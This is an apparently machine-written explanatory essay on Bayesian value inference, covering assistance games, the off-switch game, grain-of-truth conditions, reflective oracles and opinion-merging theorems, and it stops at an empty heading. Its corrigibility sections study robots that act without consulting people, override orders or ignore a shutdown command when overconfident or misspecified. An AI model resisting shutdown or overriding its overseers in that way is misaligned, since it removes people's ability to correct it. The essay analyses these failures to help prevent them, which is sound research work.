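# Misspecified priors, hypothesis classes and observation models in value inference

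## How a Bayesian agent infers values, and what its uncertainty is meant to prevent

Value inference, or value learning, is the attempt to build machines that work out what people want from what people do and say. The alternative is to write the objective by hand, which people do badly. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example: a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A value-learning machine tries to infer a reward function (economists say utility function), a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Inferring one from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

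### From behaviour to a belief about values

A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function it considers possible. The reward functions that get any probability at all make up its hypothesis class. The agent also needs an observation model (in statistics, the likelihood), which gives the probability of each piece of behaviour or feedback, given what the person values. Bayes' rule puts the two together:

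P(R | data) ∝ P(data | R) P(R)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of reward function R given the data. It is proportional to the prior probability of R multiplied by the probability of the data under R. The agent computes this product for every candidate reward function and rescales the products so that they add up to one. To choose an action, the agent averages each action's reward over the posterior and takes the action with the highest average.

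Most of the difficulty sits in the observation model. Chess players blunder, and as Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, remarks in Science Focus' *How to make AI that works, for us*, a machine that watches a blunder should not conclude that the player prefers to lose. It needs some account of how people get from what they want to what they do. The usual account is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are more likely but no option is impossible:

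P(c | R) = exp(β R(c)) / Σ exp(β R(c′))

Here c is the option the person chose, the sum runs over every option c′ the person had, and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows the person becomes more likely to choose the best option. (Some papers define β as the inverse of this.) *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula as the least committal description of someone who on average comes within a fixed margin of the best reward. It also shows that demonstrations, comparisons and physical corrections can all be treated as choices from a set of options. Switching a robot off is a choice too, since the person could have done nothing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) applies the model to learners who are still finding out what is good for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several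 justifications for the model but objects that noise alone cannot account for all the ways people fail to act optimally.

In a simple example with made-up numbers, a household robot in a room with a rug considers two hypotheses about its owner. Jeon and colleagues use the same setting for their illustrations.

| Reward function | Going round the rug | Crossing the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the rug | 2 | 0 |
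| Save time | 0 | 1 |

The robot assigns a prior probability of 0.3 to "spare the rug" and 0.7 to "save time". Going round then has an expected reward of 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and crossing 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the robot would cross. It then sees the owner walk round. With β = 1, an owner who wants to spare the rug does this with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and an owner who wants to save time does it with probability 1/(1 + e), about 0.27. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.264 and 0.188, which rescale to 0.58 and 0.42. The expected reward is now 1.17 for going round and 0.42 for crossing, so the robot goes round. A second detour by the owner would raise the probability of "spare the rug" to 0.82.

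If the robot had assumed β = 0.1, a much more erratic owner, the first detour would have raised the probability of "spare the rug" only from 0.30 to 0.33, and the robot would still have crossed. The owner behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the robot assumed about the owner beforehand.

### Why an unsure agent would accept correction

Russell builds a proposal for keeping control of very capable machines around this kind of agent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell wants to avoid machines with fixed objectives, because such a machine has a reason to resist anyone who interferes with its objective, including the people who specified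 it wrongly. He does not think designers can solve this problem by specifying the right objective. In an October 2026 interview with The Information, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, he said that building machines that know exactly what people want is an unattainable goal.

The formal version of the proposal is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward. Only the human knows the reward function, but both know the prior from which it is drawn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of strategies always exists that depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's posterior. The robot can therefore discard the rest of the history and still act optimally, but an error in its posterior can directly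 affect its actions.

The design differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out that RLHF does not encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants, and that it discourages clarifying questions by rewarding single answers that people rate highly.

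*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the clearest account of what an agent's uncertainty should achieve. In the game, a robot has a plan whose value U is known to the human but not to the robot. The robot can carry out the plan without consulting the human, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or press the off switch. A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative.

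Suppose the robot gives probability 0.7 to the plan being worth 50 and 0.3 to its being worth −80. Acting at once has an expected value of 35 − 24 = 11. Waiting has an expected value of 35, because the human will allow the good plan and stop the bad one. The difference of 24 is the expected loss that the switch prevents. In the general theorem, waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human is rational, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. The argument depends on the robot treating the human's use of the switch as evidence about U. A robot that treats a press of the switch as a random event never gains by waiting.

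Because people are not perfectly rational, whether the robot waits for the human depends on how confident it is in the plan. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to arbitrary beliefs about the plan and about the human's reliability. If the human decides wrongly one time in twenty, waiting is still worth about 32 under the beliefs above, far more than acting. But a robot that gives the plan a 0.99 chance of being good expects 48.7 from acting and 47.0 from waiting, so it goes ahead without asking.

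Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent "overconfident in its utility evaluations will be difficult to correct". But designers cannot simply add uncertainty. In the simulations, the robot is most useful when the spread of its belief equals that of the true Bayesian posterior, and more uncertainty makes it less useful.

### The correct-posterior condition

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask what a robot gains by sometimes ignoring orders. At each step the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to follow the order. The "autonomy advantage" is the expected reward of the action the robot takes minus that of the action the human ordered. Their first theorem shows that this advantage is never negative for a robot that picks the best action for the average of its posterior, in a setting where one step does not affect the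 next.

The proof is that the ordered action is among the robot's options, and the robot takes whichever option has the highest expected reward given everything it has seen. It therefore cannot expect to do worse than it would by obeying.

The expectation in the proof is an average over the robot's own posterior. Owners will experience that average only if their reward functions come from the robot's prior and their orders arise as its observation model assumes. So departing from a person's orders does not hurt on average if the robot's posterior is correct. A robot with the correct posterior can still be uncertain and still makes mistakes, but about as often as its probabilities imply.

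Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points to this condition in both the obedience theorem and the off-switch theorem, and builds small games in which a robot with a faulty reward function ignores a command to shut down. In the off-switch case, if the human is perfectly rational and the robot knows it, waiting does no harm whatever the robot believes about the plan. But any realistic robot must allow for human error, and then whether it listens depends on its own estimate of the plan. Russell attaches a similar proviso to assistance games in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where the guarantee that the robot has non-negative value to people rests on assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. Support means the set of hypotheses that the prior gives nonzero probability.

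### Three ways to get the posterior wrong

A posterior can be wrong because the prior weights are poor, the hypothesis class doesn't include the true hypothesis, or the observation model is incorrect. The rug example can illustrate all three.

Poor weights are the easiest of these errors to correct, because more data fixes them as long as the hypotheses predict different behaviour. If the owner wants to spare the rug but the robot initially gives that only a one in a hundred chance, observing four detours in a row is enough to change the robot's route. Milli and colleagues rely on the general result that if the prior puts some probability on the true parameters, the posterior mean converges to them as orders accumulate.

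A Bayesian agent may not identify the right values in time, even when its hypothesis class includes them. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot who take turns adding blocks to a structure, where the person wants one of two shapes. At the decisive move, the wanted shape requires a block at the side, while the other shape allows a block at the side or on top. Even if the person is perfectly rational, a side block is only twice as likely under the wanted shape as under the other. If the robot initially gave the wanted shape a probability of 0.3, a side block raises it to only 0.46, and the robot finishes the wrong structure. A block on top would not help, because only the other shape allows it. Whenever the robot starts with a probability above two thirds on the wrong shape, nothing the person does can stop it from building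 that shape. As a remedy, they propose a robot that interprets the person's moves as deliberate signals.

Now suppose the owner walks around the rug because the boards under it creak and a baby sleeps next door. Neither of the robot's hypotheses involves noise, so the true explanation has a prior probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of data can raise that probability. Each detour instead makes the robot more confident that the rug is what matters. When someone takes the rug away for cleaning, the robot drives straight over the boards.

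With a wrong observation model, a robot may favor a wrong reward function even when the right one is in its hypothesis class. For example, an owner may want to save time but habitually walk around a spot where a table used to stand. The robot assumes that people choose by reward, plus some noise, so it treats every habitual detour as evidence against "save time". More data generally cannot fix this either, and here it drives the robot away from the truth. Some errors in the observation model are milder. Milli and colleagues show that a wrong rationality parameter does not change a robot's actions if the robot uses the single best-fitting reward function and no prior, though it can change the actions of the robot in their first theorem.

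In statistics, realizability is the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the class. A model is misspecified when no hypothesis in the class, combined with the observation model, describes how the data arise. Misspecification therefore includes the creaking boards and the habit, but not poor weights. The errors it produces can be slight or very large.

### Why held-out data do not test the inference

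In most applied statistics, people can eventually check their estimates against the quantity they care about. For example, a bank that estimates who will repay a loan can set aside some past loans, predict which were repaid, and compare the predictions with its records.

The robot can never check its estimate of the owner's values against the values themselves. It can set aside some of the owner's walks and test itself on those, but the test measures only how well it predicts walks. "Spare the rug" passes that test in the house with the creaking boards as long as the rug stays where it is, and it also passes in the house with the habit. The Boltzmann formula makes the problem easy to see, because β and R enter it only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. A person who tends to choose what is good for them would therefore behave identically to a person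 with exactly opposite values who tends to choose what is bad for them, however many choices the robot recorded. Anyone would dismiss the second description, but only because of what they already know about people. Asking the owner outright helps only to a point, since an answer is also behaviour and needs its own observation model.

Experimenters can avoid this difficulty by specifying the goal themselves. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft. The task had more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than twenty in earlier studies. A simulated builder working alone completed 70.8% of the target house in about 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, it completed 79.8% and needed 158. The test houses came from the same collection of designs as the training houses. The researchers could calculate the percentages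 because they had each target on file as a grid of blocks, but no such record exists of what the owner of the rug wants.

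## The grain-of-truth condition: why the true hypothesis needs positive prior probability

The robot in the house with the creaking boards never learned about the sleeping baby, because none of its hypotheses involved noise. The rule behind this failure takes one line of algebra. A hypothesis here means a reward function together with an observation model, since only the two together give the data a probability. Let w(ν) be the prior probability of hypothesis ν, let ν(x) be the probability of the data x if ν is true, and let ξ(x) be the average of these probabilities over the hypothesis class, weighted by the prior. With the rescaling written out, Bayes' rule is

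w(ν | x) = w(ν) ν(x) / ξ(x)

If w(ν) is zero, the posterior probability of ν is zero too, whatever the robot observes. The formula fails only when every hypothesis in the class gives the data probability zero. Then ξ(x) is zero, so the robot has no posterior and its designers find out that something is wrong. This never happens with the Boltzmann-rational model, because it gives every available choice some probability under every reward function.

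### What a positive weight guarantees

The situation is very different if the truth has any positive weight, however small. The average ξ, which statisticians call a Bayes mixture, is also the agent's forecast of what it will observe. Suppose that hypothesis μ describes the process that really produces the data, and that its prior weight is w. The mixture is a sum of terms, none of them negative, and w μ(x) is one of the terms. So for every possible sequence of observations x,

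ξ(x) ≥ w μ(x)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

ln μ(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln w

A forecaster's log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed outcome. The left-hand side is therefore the mixture's total excess log-loss over a forecaster who knew the true hypothesis from the start, and it never exceeds −ln w, however long the sequence. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) builds convergence results on this inequality without assuming that the observations are independent or that the process stays the same over time.

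If w is 1/1000, the excess is at most 6.9 nats over all time. (A nat is the unit of log-loss under the natural logarithm.) Suppose the rug robot gives "spare the rug" this weight and "save time" the remaining 999/1000, and the owner wants to spare the rug. The robot predicts a detour with probability 0.27, but the true probability is 0.88, so its log-loss on the first detour is about 1.2 nats higher than that of a predictor who knew what the owner wanted. After six detours in a row, the probability of "spare the rug" has risen to 0.55 and the total excess is 6.3 nats. Later observations can add at most another 0.6 nats.

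Bayes' rule also explains why the total excess log-loss is bounded. It implies that μ(x)/ξ(x) equals the posterior probability of the true hypothesis divided by its prior probability w, so the excess log-loss is the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has grown. A probability that starts at 1/1000 can grow at most a thousandfold. When w is zero, −ln w is infinite and there is no bound.

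Forecasts can still be good when the true process has zero prior weight. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, considers a true process that is outside the class but close to a member of it. The expected excess log loss is at most −ln w, where w is that member's prior weight, plus the KL divergence of the true process from that member over the whole sequence. This divergence is the expected log-likelihood advantage of the true process over the member. The bound is useful only if the total divergence stays small. If the member does worse by an average of 0.01 nats per observation, the divergence reaches 100 nats after 10,000 observations.

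A smooth prior over a real-valued reward parameter, such as how much the owner cares about the rug, gives every exact value probability zero. Under mild conditions, it is enough for the prior density to be positive at the true value. The excess then has no fixed upper bound, but it grows only as (d/2) ln n for d parameters and n observations. With one parameter, going from a thousand observations to a million adds about 3.5 nats.

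All these bounds concern the prediction of observations. Hutter states that the aim is to predict the next symbol well, which is separate from identifying the true environment. Suppose the robot does have a hypothesis about creaking boards, with weight 1/1000, and gives the other 999/1000 to the rug. As long as the rug lies on the boards, both hypotheses assign every walk the same probability. The robot's excess log-loss is zero from the first day, and it keeps assigning 99.9% probability to the wrong explanation. Hutter extends the results to decisions, but the loss in that theorem depends on the agent's choice and the next observation. How bad the robot's mistakes are depends on the owner's reward function, which the robot never observes.

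### Players who reason about each other

The same condition is much harder to meet in game theory. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) studies players who repeatedly play the same game against each other. A strategy specifies a player's next move after any history of play. Each player knows their own payoffs, has a prior over the other's strategies, and plays a best response, meaning a strategy with the highest expected payoff under those beliefs. A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if they assign positive probability to the opponent's actual strategy. If both players' beliefs meet this condition, the players eventually predict each other accurately and come close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The proof relies on a theorem about when the opinions of different observers merge.

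In a game, an opponent chooses a strategy by reasoning about the first player, including what the first player believes about the opponent. Each player's prior must therefore give positive probability to a strategy that the other player chose by reasoning about that same prior. In game theory, the grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is wide enough to be interesting and still includes the best responses to beliefs about that class.

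*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any single round by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The class contains the strategies that cooperate until a fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to such an opponent is to cooperate until a defection seems close enough and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. If tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, is added, the best response may fall outside the class. A player who may be facing tit for tat can have reason to try cooperating again after a defection, at a time of their own choosing, and no strategy in the class does that.

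A diagonal argument shows that a mixture with computable forecasts cannot give positive weight to every computable strategy. Suppose player A uses such a mixture to forecast player B's moves. In each round, B can compute A's forecast and make whichever of two moves A considers less likely. A then gives B's actual move a probability of at most one half, so A's log loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, per round. A forecaster who knew B's strategy would have zero loss. If A's prior gave this strategy a weight of 1/1000, A's total excess loss could never pass ln 1000, or about 6.91 nats, but after ten rounds it is at least 6.93. The same calculation rules out every other positive weight, given enough rounds, so B's strategy must have weight zero even though it is computable.

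If A adds the strategy to the class, A's forecasts change, and B can build a new contrary strategy from the new forecasts. A could instead use a forecast that no program can calculate and that covers every computable strategy, but the best responses to it are in general not computable either, so they fall outside the class. B's behaviour is plausible because it is what the second player should do in matching pennies, where the first player wins if two coins match and the second wins if they differ.

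John Nachbar proved more general results of this kind. Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, shows that in many repeated games, players who optimise against sufficiently diverse beliefs each choose a strategy that the opponent was certain they would not play. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves that for a large class of games no beliefs are at once learnable, diverse and consistent. Restricting everyone to an agreed list of strategies doesn't help much. Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, object that the players would somehow have to settle on the same list beforehand, and would then have little left to learn.

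In reply to Nachbar's results, Norman (2022) points out in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not everything an opponent might do. This weaker requirement is consistent in many of the games those results cover, including coordination games.

### The same circle in assistance games

A person in an assistance game also reasons about the machine that is modelling them. An owner who sees that the robot has drawn the wrong lesson from a detour may cross the rug three times in a row just to correct it. If the robot's observation model assumes that people walk only to get somewhere, the robot will misread those crossings. A better model would include the owner's attempts to teach, but the best way to teach depends on how the robot interprets each walk, which depends in turn on the robot's model of the owner. Meulemans,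 Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that an agent can model others accurately only if it allows for the beliefs they are forming about it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem avoids the circularity by assuming that the person follows their part of the optimal pair of strategies, which makes the robot's model of the person correct. The owner of a real robot has never seen that strategy and may not be able to carry it out.

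Shared goals remove some of the difficulty. The owner gains nothing by being unpredictable, so it has no reason to play the contrary strategy from matching pennies, and Norman's result about coordination games suggests that learning can work when players want to be understood. However, Kalai and Lehrer's players know their own payoffs, while the robot doesn't because its payoff is the owner's reward. Each of the robot's hypotheses must therefore combine a reward function with a way the owner might behave towards a learner, and the true combination needs positive prior probability.

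### How reflective oracles close the class

Leike and colleagues found a class that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. They used a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that Fallenstein and Taylor had introduced with Paul Christiano the year before. In computability theory, an oracle is a black box that a program can consult in a single step. A reflective oracle takes a program, an input and a fraction p, and answers whether the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p. The program may use random numbers and may itself consult the same oracle.

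This invites a version of the liar paradox. A program could ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong. An oracle may randomise only when the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly the threshold p in the query, or when the program might never produce an output.

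With the oracle, a player can find the probabilities of another player's moves without simulating that player's reasoning, which would lead to an infinite regress. The player asks whether the probability is above one half, then above a quarter or three quarters, and so on, halving the interval each time. The class consists of all strategies that a program can carry out with the oracle's help. Such a program can also compute a mixture over the whole class and a best response to that mixture. To choose between two moves, the player writes a program whose probability of outputting 1 is above one half exactly when the first move has the higher expected value, and asks the oracle about it. If the moves are equally good, the oracle may answer randomly, which does no harm.

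The contrary player B from the diagonal argument is now in the class. Suppose A gives B's strategy a weight of 1/1000. Whenever A's forecast differs from one half, B can still make the move A considers less likely, which adds at least 0.693 nats to A's log loss. By the −ln w bound, this happens fewer than ten times on average. In all other rounds, A's forecast is exactly one half and B's move depends on a random answer from the oracle, so in the long run B's moves are fair coin flips and A forecasts them correctly.

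*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the complete version of the theory. It covers any computable game that unfolds over time, including games in which players see only part of what happens and don't know the rules. It also gives a proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting, which the 2016 paper had not fully worked out. The construction doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorems, because they require that every randomising strategy in the class has a similar deterministic one, and here some randomising strategies don't.

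A grain of truth does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to build agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, because its own choice is evidence of what the copy will do. In standard game theory, the rational choice is to defect.

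### What a real machine does not get

No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to the right answer. Their program builds a table of answers, checks it by running the first k programs for k steps, then extends the table and checks again. If it finds no consistent extension, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each entry eventually settles, but a user who stops the program cannot tell whether a given entry has settled. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical", though they expect that it could lead to practical methods.

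The theorems also require every player to consult the same oracle. Two oracles may give different answers when a question has more than one permissible answer, so players who use different oracles can be wrong about each other. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for humans, but speculate that it might be reasonable for people who share a culture. For a robot and its owner, it would mean that both resolve every question about what one thinks the other thinks in the same way.

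Even with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent can act badly forever if it doesn't know the game. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies whose priors give positive probability to the truth but far more to the hypothesis that any change in their pattern of play leads to zero reward from then on. One keeps playing heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The second player wins a third of the rounds and could win all of them, but never tries anything else. Thompson sampling fixes this. The agent draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again, which makes it explore enough to approach a best response. A household robot that explored this way would sometimes handle its owner's belongings according to reward functions it considers unlikely.

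Finally, the players in these theorems either know their own payoffs or observe a reward at every step, so the second player could discover that tails wins by trying it. A robot that crosses the rug, however, observes only the rug and perhaps the owner's face, and it needs an observation model to infer the reward from the face.

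## When evidence brings different priors together, and when it does not

Kalai and Lehrer's players come to predict each other because of a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It concerns two Bayesians who start from different priors and watch the same infinite sequence of observations. Many statisticians cite it to explain why the choice of prior need not be a concern, since enough shared evidence makes the differences disappear. If that held for value inference, a machine's starting assumptions about its owner would stop mattering once it had observed the owner for long enough.

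### The merging theorem

Let P and Q be two observers' probability distributions over endless sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if Q gives probability zero to every event to which P gives probability zero. Put simply, whatever P rules out, Q rules out too. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 when they agree about everything and 1 when one is certain of something that the other rules out. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture with a full proof, gives the theorem in this form:

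If Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then with Q-probability one, the total variation distance between P(· | x₁…xₙ) and Q(· | x₁…xₙ) tends to zero as n grows.

The dot stands for any event in the remaining future, so the observers come to agree about long-run patterns as well as the next observation. The guarantee holds with probability one according to Q. It therefore describes what will happen if Q is the true process, but if Q is only somebody's opinion, it shows only that this person is certain the two will agree. For both observers to be certain of agreement, each distribution must be absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

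A prior meets the premise if it contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true process Q some positive weight w. As in the bound on log-loss, the agent then has P(A) ≥ wQ(A) for every event A, so any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. The agent's forecasts therefore merge with those of Q.

The proof follows the ratio Zₙ of the probability that Q gave to the first n observations to the probability that P gave them. Under P, the expected next value of this ratio always equals its current value, and processes of this kind (martingales) settle down to a limit if they never go below zero. Absolute continuity makes the limit Z positive and finite with Q-probability one, and the distance between the two forecasts after n observations is

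dₙ = E_P[ |Z − Zₙ| given x₁…xₙ ] / 2Zₙ

The numerator measures how far the ratio is still expected to move under P. If the observers disagreed about some future event, the ratio would move when the event happened or didn't. So once the ratio has stopped moving, they no longer disagree about future events.

QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A sceptic initially expects heads about 11% of the time and an optimist about 89%, but both give some probability to every range of biases. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point, but the total variation distance between their beliefs about the long-run share of heads has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23. They still give probabilities of about 0.41 and 0.64 to that share being above 64%.

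Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this coin, because both observers' smooth priors give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly 65%, which the true process makes certain. Their convergence follows instead from the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. In a well-behaved model with a few parameters, the posterior ends up close to a normal curve around the observed frequency, whatever smooth prior it started from.

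### How much agreement the premise assumes

With finitely many possible outcomes, absolute continuity excludes little besides dogmatism, since it holds whenever both observers give every outcome some probability. It is harder to satisfy for infinite sequences, because there are uncountably many of them and no prior can give each one a positive probability. Every prior therefore gives zero probability to many sets of sequences, and two priors need not agree on which sets those are.

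In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, because nobody can say which distribution a rational prior should be absolutely continuous with respect to. The condition also has little to do with how close two opinions are. It fails if one person gives an event probability zero and another gives it one in a million, but it can hold if they give it probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99.

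Two priors are unlikely to satisfy this condition by chance. In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, Miller and Sanchirico (1997) treat a prior over strings of zeros and ones as a list of branch probabilities, which give the chance that the next digit is a one after each finite history. They draw these lists at random. The draw need only meet one of two loose conditions along every string. Either the branch probabilities do not concentrate on particular values in the long run, or those far apart on the string are nearly independent and keep varying. Whatever the true process, a prior drawn this way almost surely has no chance of merging with it, even in the weak sense of agreeing about the next digit. Two priors drawn this way also almost surely never merge with each other.

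In one of their examples, each person in a population is certain that a coin has a particular bias, and these biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance of drawing the person with the right bias is zero. In another, every branch probability is either 1/3 or 2/3, chosen by a fair coin flip, so a randomly drawn person is wrong by 1/3 infinitely often.

Designers do not draw priors at random, and a robot that spread its prior over all the coin's possible biases would learn the true one easily. But Miller and Sanchirico object to the habit of assuming that beliefs normally converge and that only perverse priors prevent it. On their result, a designer has to build convergence in. They conclude that theories of learning need substantive restrictions on beliefs, preferably taken from experiments on how people behave.

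Nielsen and Stewart work out what happens when the premise holds only in part. Any Q can be written as

Q = δQ₁ + (1 − δ)Q₂

where Q₁ is absolutely continuous with respect to P, and Q₂ is certain of some event that P rules out. They assume that P allows every finite run of observations that Q allows, and that the evidence eventually settles every question the observers care about. Their Consensus-or-Polarization Law is that Q then gives probability δ to merging with P and probability 1 − δ to polarising, which means that the total variation distance tends to 1. A lasting distance of 0.6, for instance, has probability zero. The proof treats Q as a coin flip between its two parts. If the data come from Q₁, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If they come from Q₂, P has given probability zero to something true, and no updating can change that.

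Suppose Ada is certain that a coin is fair, while Ben gives probability 0.9 to its being fair and 0.1 to its landing heads 60% of the time. Taking Ada as P and Ben as Q, δ is 0.9, so Ben sees a 10% chance that they will polarise. If the coin is biased, Ben will learn this from the tosses, but Ada will go on believing it is fair. Their forecasts for any single toss will then differ by only 0.1, but Ben will be almost certain that the long-run share of heads is 60%, while Ada will be certain that it is not. Ada, who has ruled out bias from the start, is sure that they will end up agreeing, because Ben gives her distribution a weight of 0.9, which makes it absolutely continuous with respect to his.

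Shared evidence can also drive people apart for a while even when their priors meet the premise. Nielsen and Stewart describe two people who give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 to an event, such as a shop being open, and are about to see the result of an unrelated fair coin toss. Both give probability 0.5 to the claim that either the shop is open and the coin lands heads, or the shop is closed and the coin lands tails. When they see heads, their probabilities for that claim change to 0.1 and 0.9. Evidence moves two people's probabilities for a claim in opposite directions like this whenever one of them thinks the evidence is more likely if the claim is true and the other thinks it is less likely. This can easily happen to two robots with different observation models when they watch the same person.

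### Must a Bayesian be certain of success?

A related theorem concerns a single observer. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian must give probability one to her posterior converging on the truth about any hypothesis that the full, endless sequence of data would settle. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, considers this a defect. (Orgulity is an old word for pride.)

Belot imagines an observer who sees a string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether it eventually repeats itself forever. Any finite stretch is compatible with either answer. Belot calls her open-minded if, whatever digits she has seen so far, some continuation would bring her probability of repetition to at least one half and another would bring it below one half. A trickster can exploit this by showing her repeating digits until she thinks repetition at least as likely as not, then irregular digits until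 she thinks it less likely than not, and so on without end, so that she never settles on an answer.

Belot uses a topological notion of typicality to show that such strings are common. The notion can be explained with a game in which two players write a string together, taking turns to add as many digits as they like. A set of strings is typical if the player who moves second can force the string into it, whatever the opponent writes. The strings that leave an open-minded observer wavering forever are typical, because at every turn the second player can add digits that push her probability above one half and then below it. Yet she must give probability zero to encountering such a string. Belot concludes that Bayesianism rules out "a reasonable epistemological modesty".

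In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues reply that this notion of typicality is a bad guide to belief. In a typical string, the share of ones swings forever between values close to 0 and close to 1. An observer who gave probability zero to every untypical set would therefore be certain, whatever she saw, that no coin's frequency of heads ever settles down, which is also dogmatic and much less useful.

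How widely Belot's phenomenon occurs depends on the question. Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, shows that for several classes of questions that are close to continuous (roughly, finite data can settle or nearly settle them), Bayesians converge to the truth on typical strings as well as with probability one. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which they do not converge on typical strings. Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry goes away if convergence is understood as learning from an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, accepts that some hypotheses may remain beyond any finite investigation. He argues that standard probability theory cannot express this properly and proposes a nonstandard framework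 that can.

Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, gives another response. The convergence theorem needs countable additivity, the rule that the probability of a union of infinitely many mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Some Bayesians require this only for finitely many events, and Elga points out that they are free to doubt their own convergence. In his example, a coin lands heads 10% of the time until some toss and 90% of the time after it, but each particular toss has probability zero of being the one where the coin changes. Over any finite number of tosses, the coin therefore behaves like a 10% coin with probability one, yet its long-run share of heads is 90%. An observer gives probability one half to this coin and one half to its mirror image. If the share of heads in fact settles at 10%, she becomes certain that it will settle at 90%.

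Cisewski and colleagues deny that this observer is humble. No matter how many tosses she has seen, she is certain that the change is still to come, and so she is always certain that her opinion is approaching the truth.

Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, make a more practical objection, which also applies to a later proposal by Nielsen and Stewart. They call an observer's probabilities deceptive when they converge to certainty in a falsehood. If every string leads her to certainty in either the truth or a falsehood, she cannot tell which has happened, and her decisions depend only on her current probabilities. An observer who initially assigned a 30% chance to being deceived will end up acting exactly like one who assigned it no chance. The objection also applies to a machine that is supposed to stay correctable because it is unsure. Its initial doubts about its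 own learning offer no protection if they are no longer in its posterior when it acts.

Cisewski and colleagues would instead judge modesty by whether shared evidence can bring rivals together. When two people rule out different things, Cisewski and colleagues suggest that each person mix a little of the other's distribution into their own, which restores the premise of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. If Ada gave Ben's opinion a weight of 0.01, she would give the biased coin a probability of 0.001. If the coin were biased, she would need roughly 340 tosses to consider that as likely as not, and she would be sure of it soon after.

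### Agreement about behaviour without agreement about values

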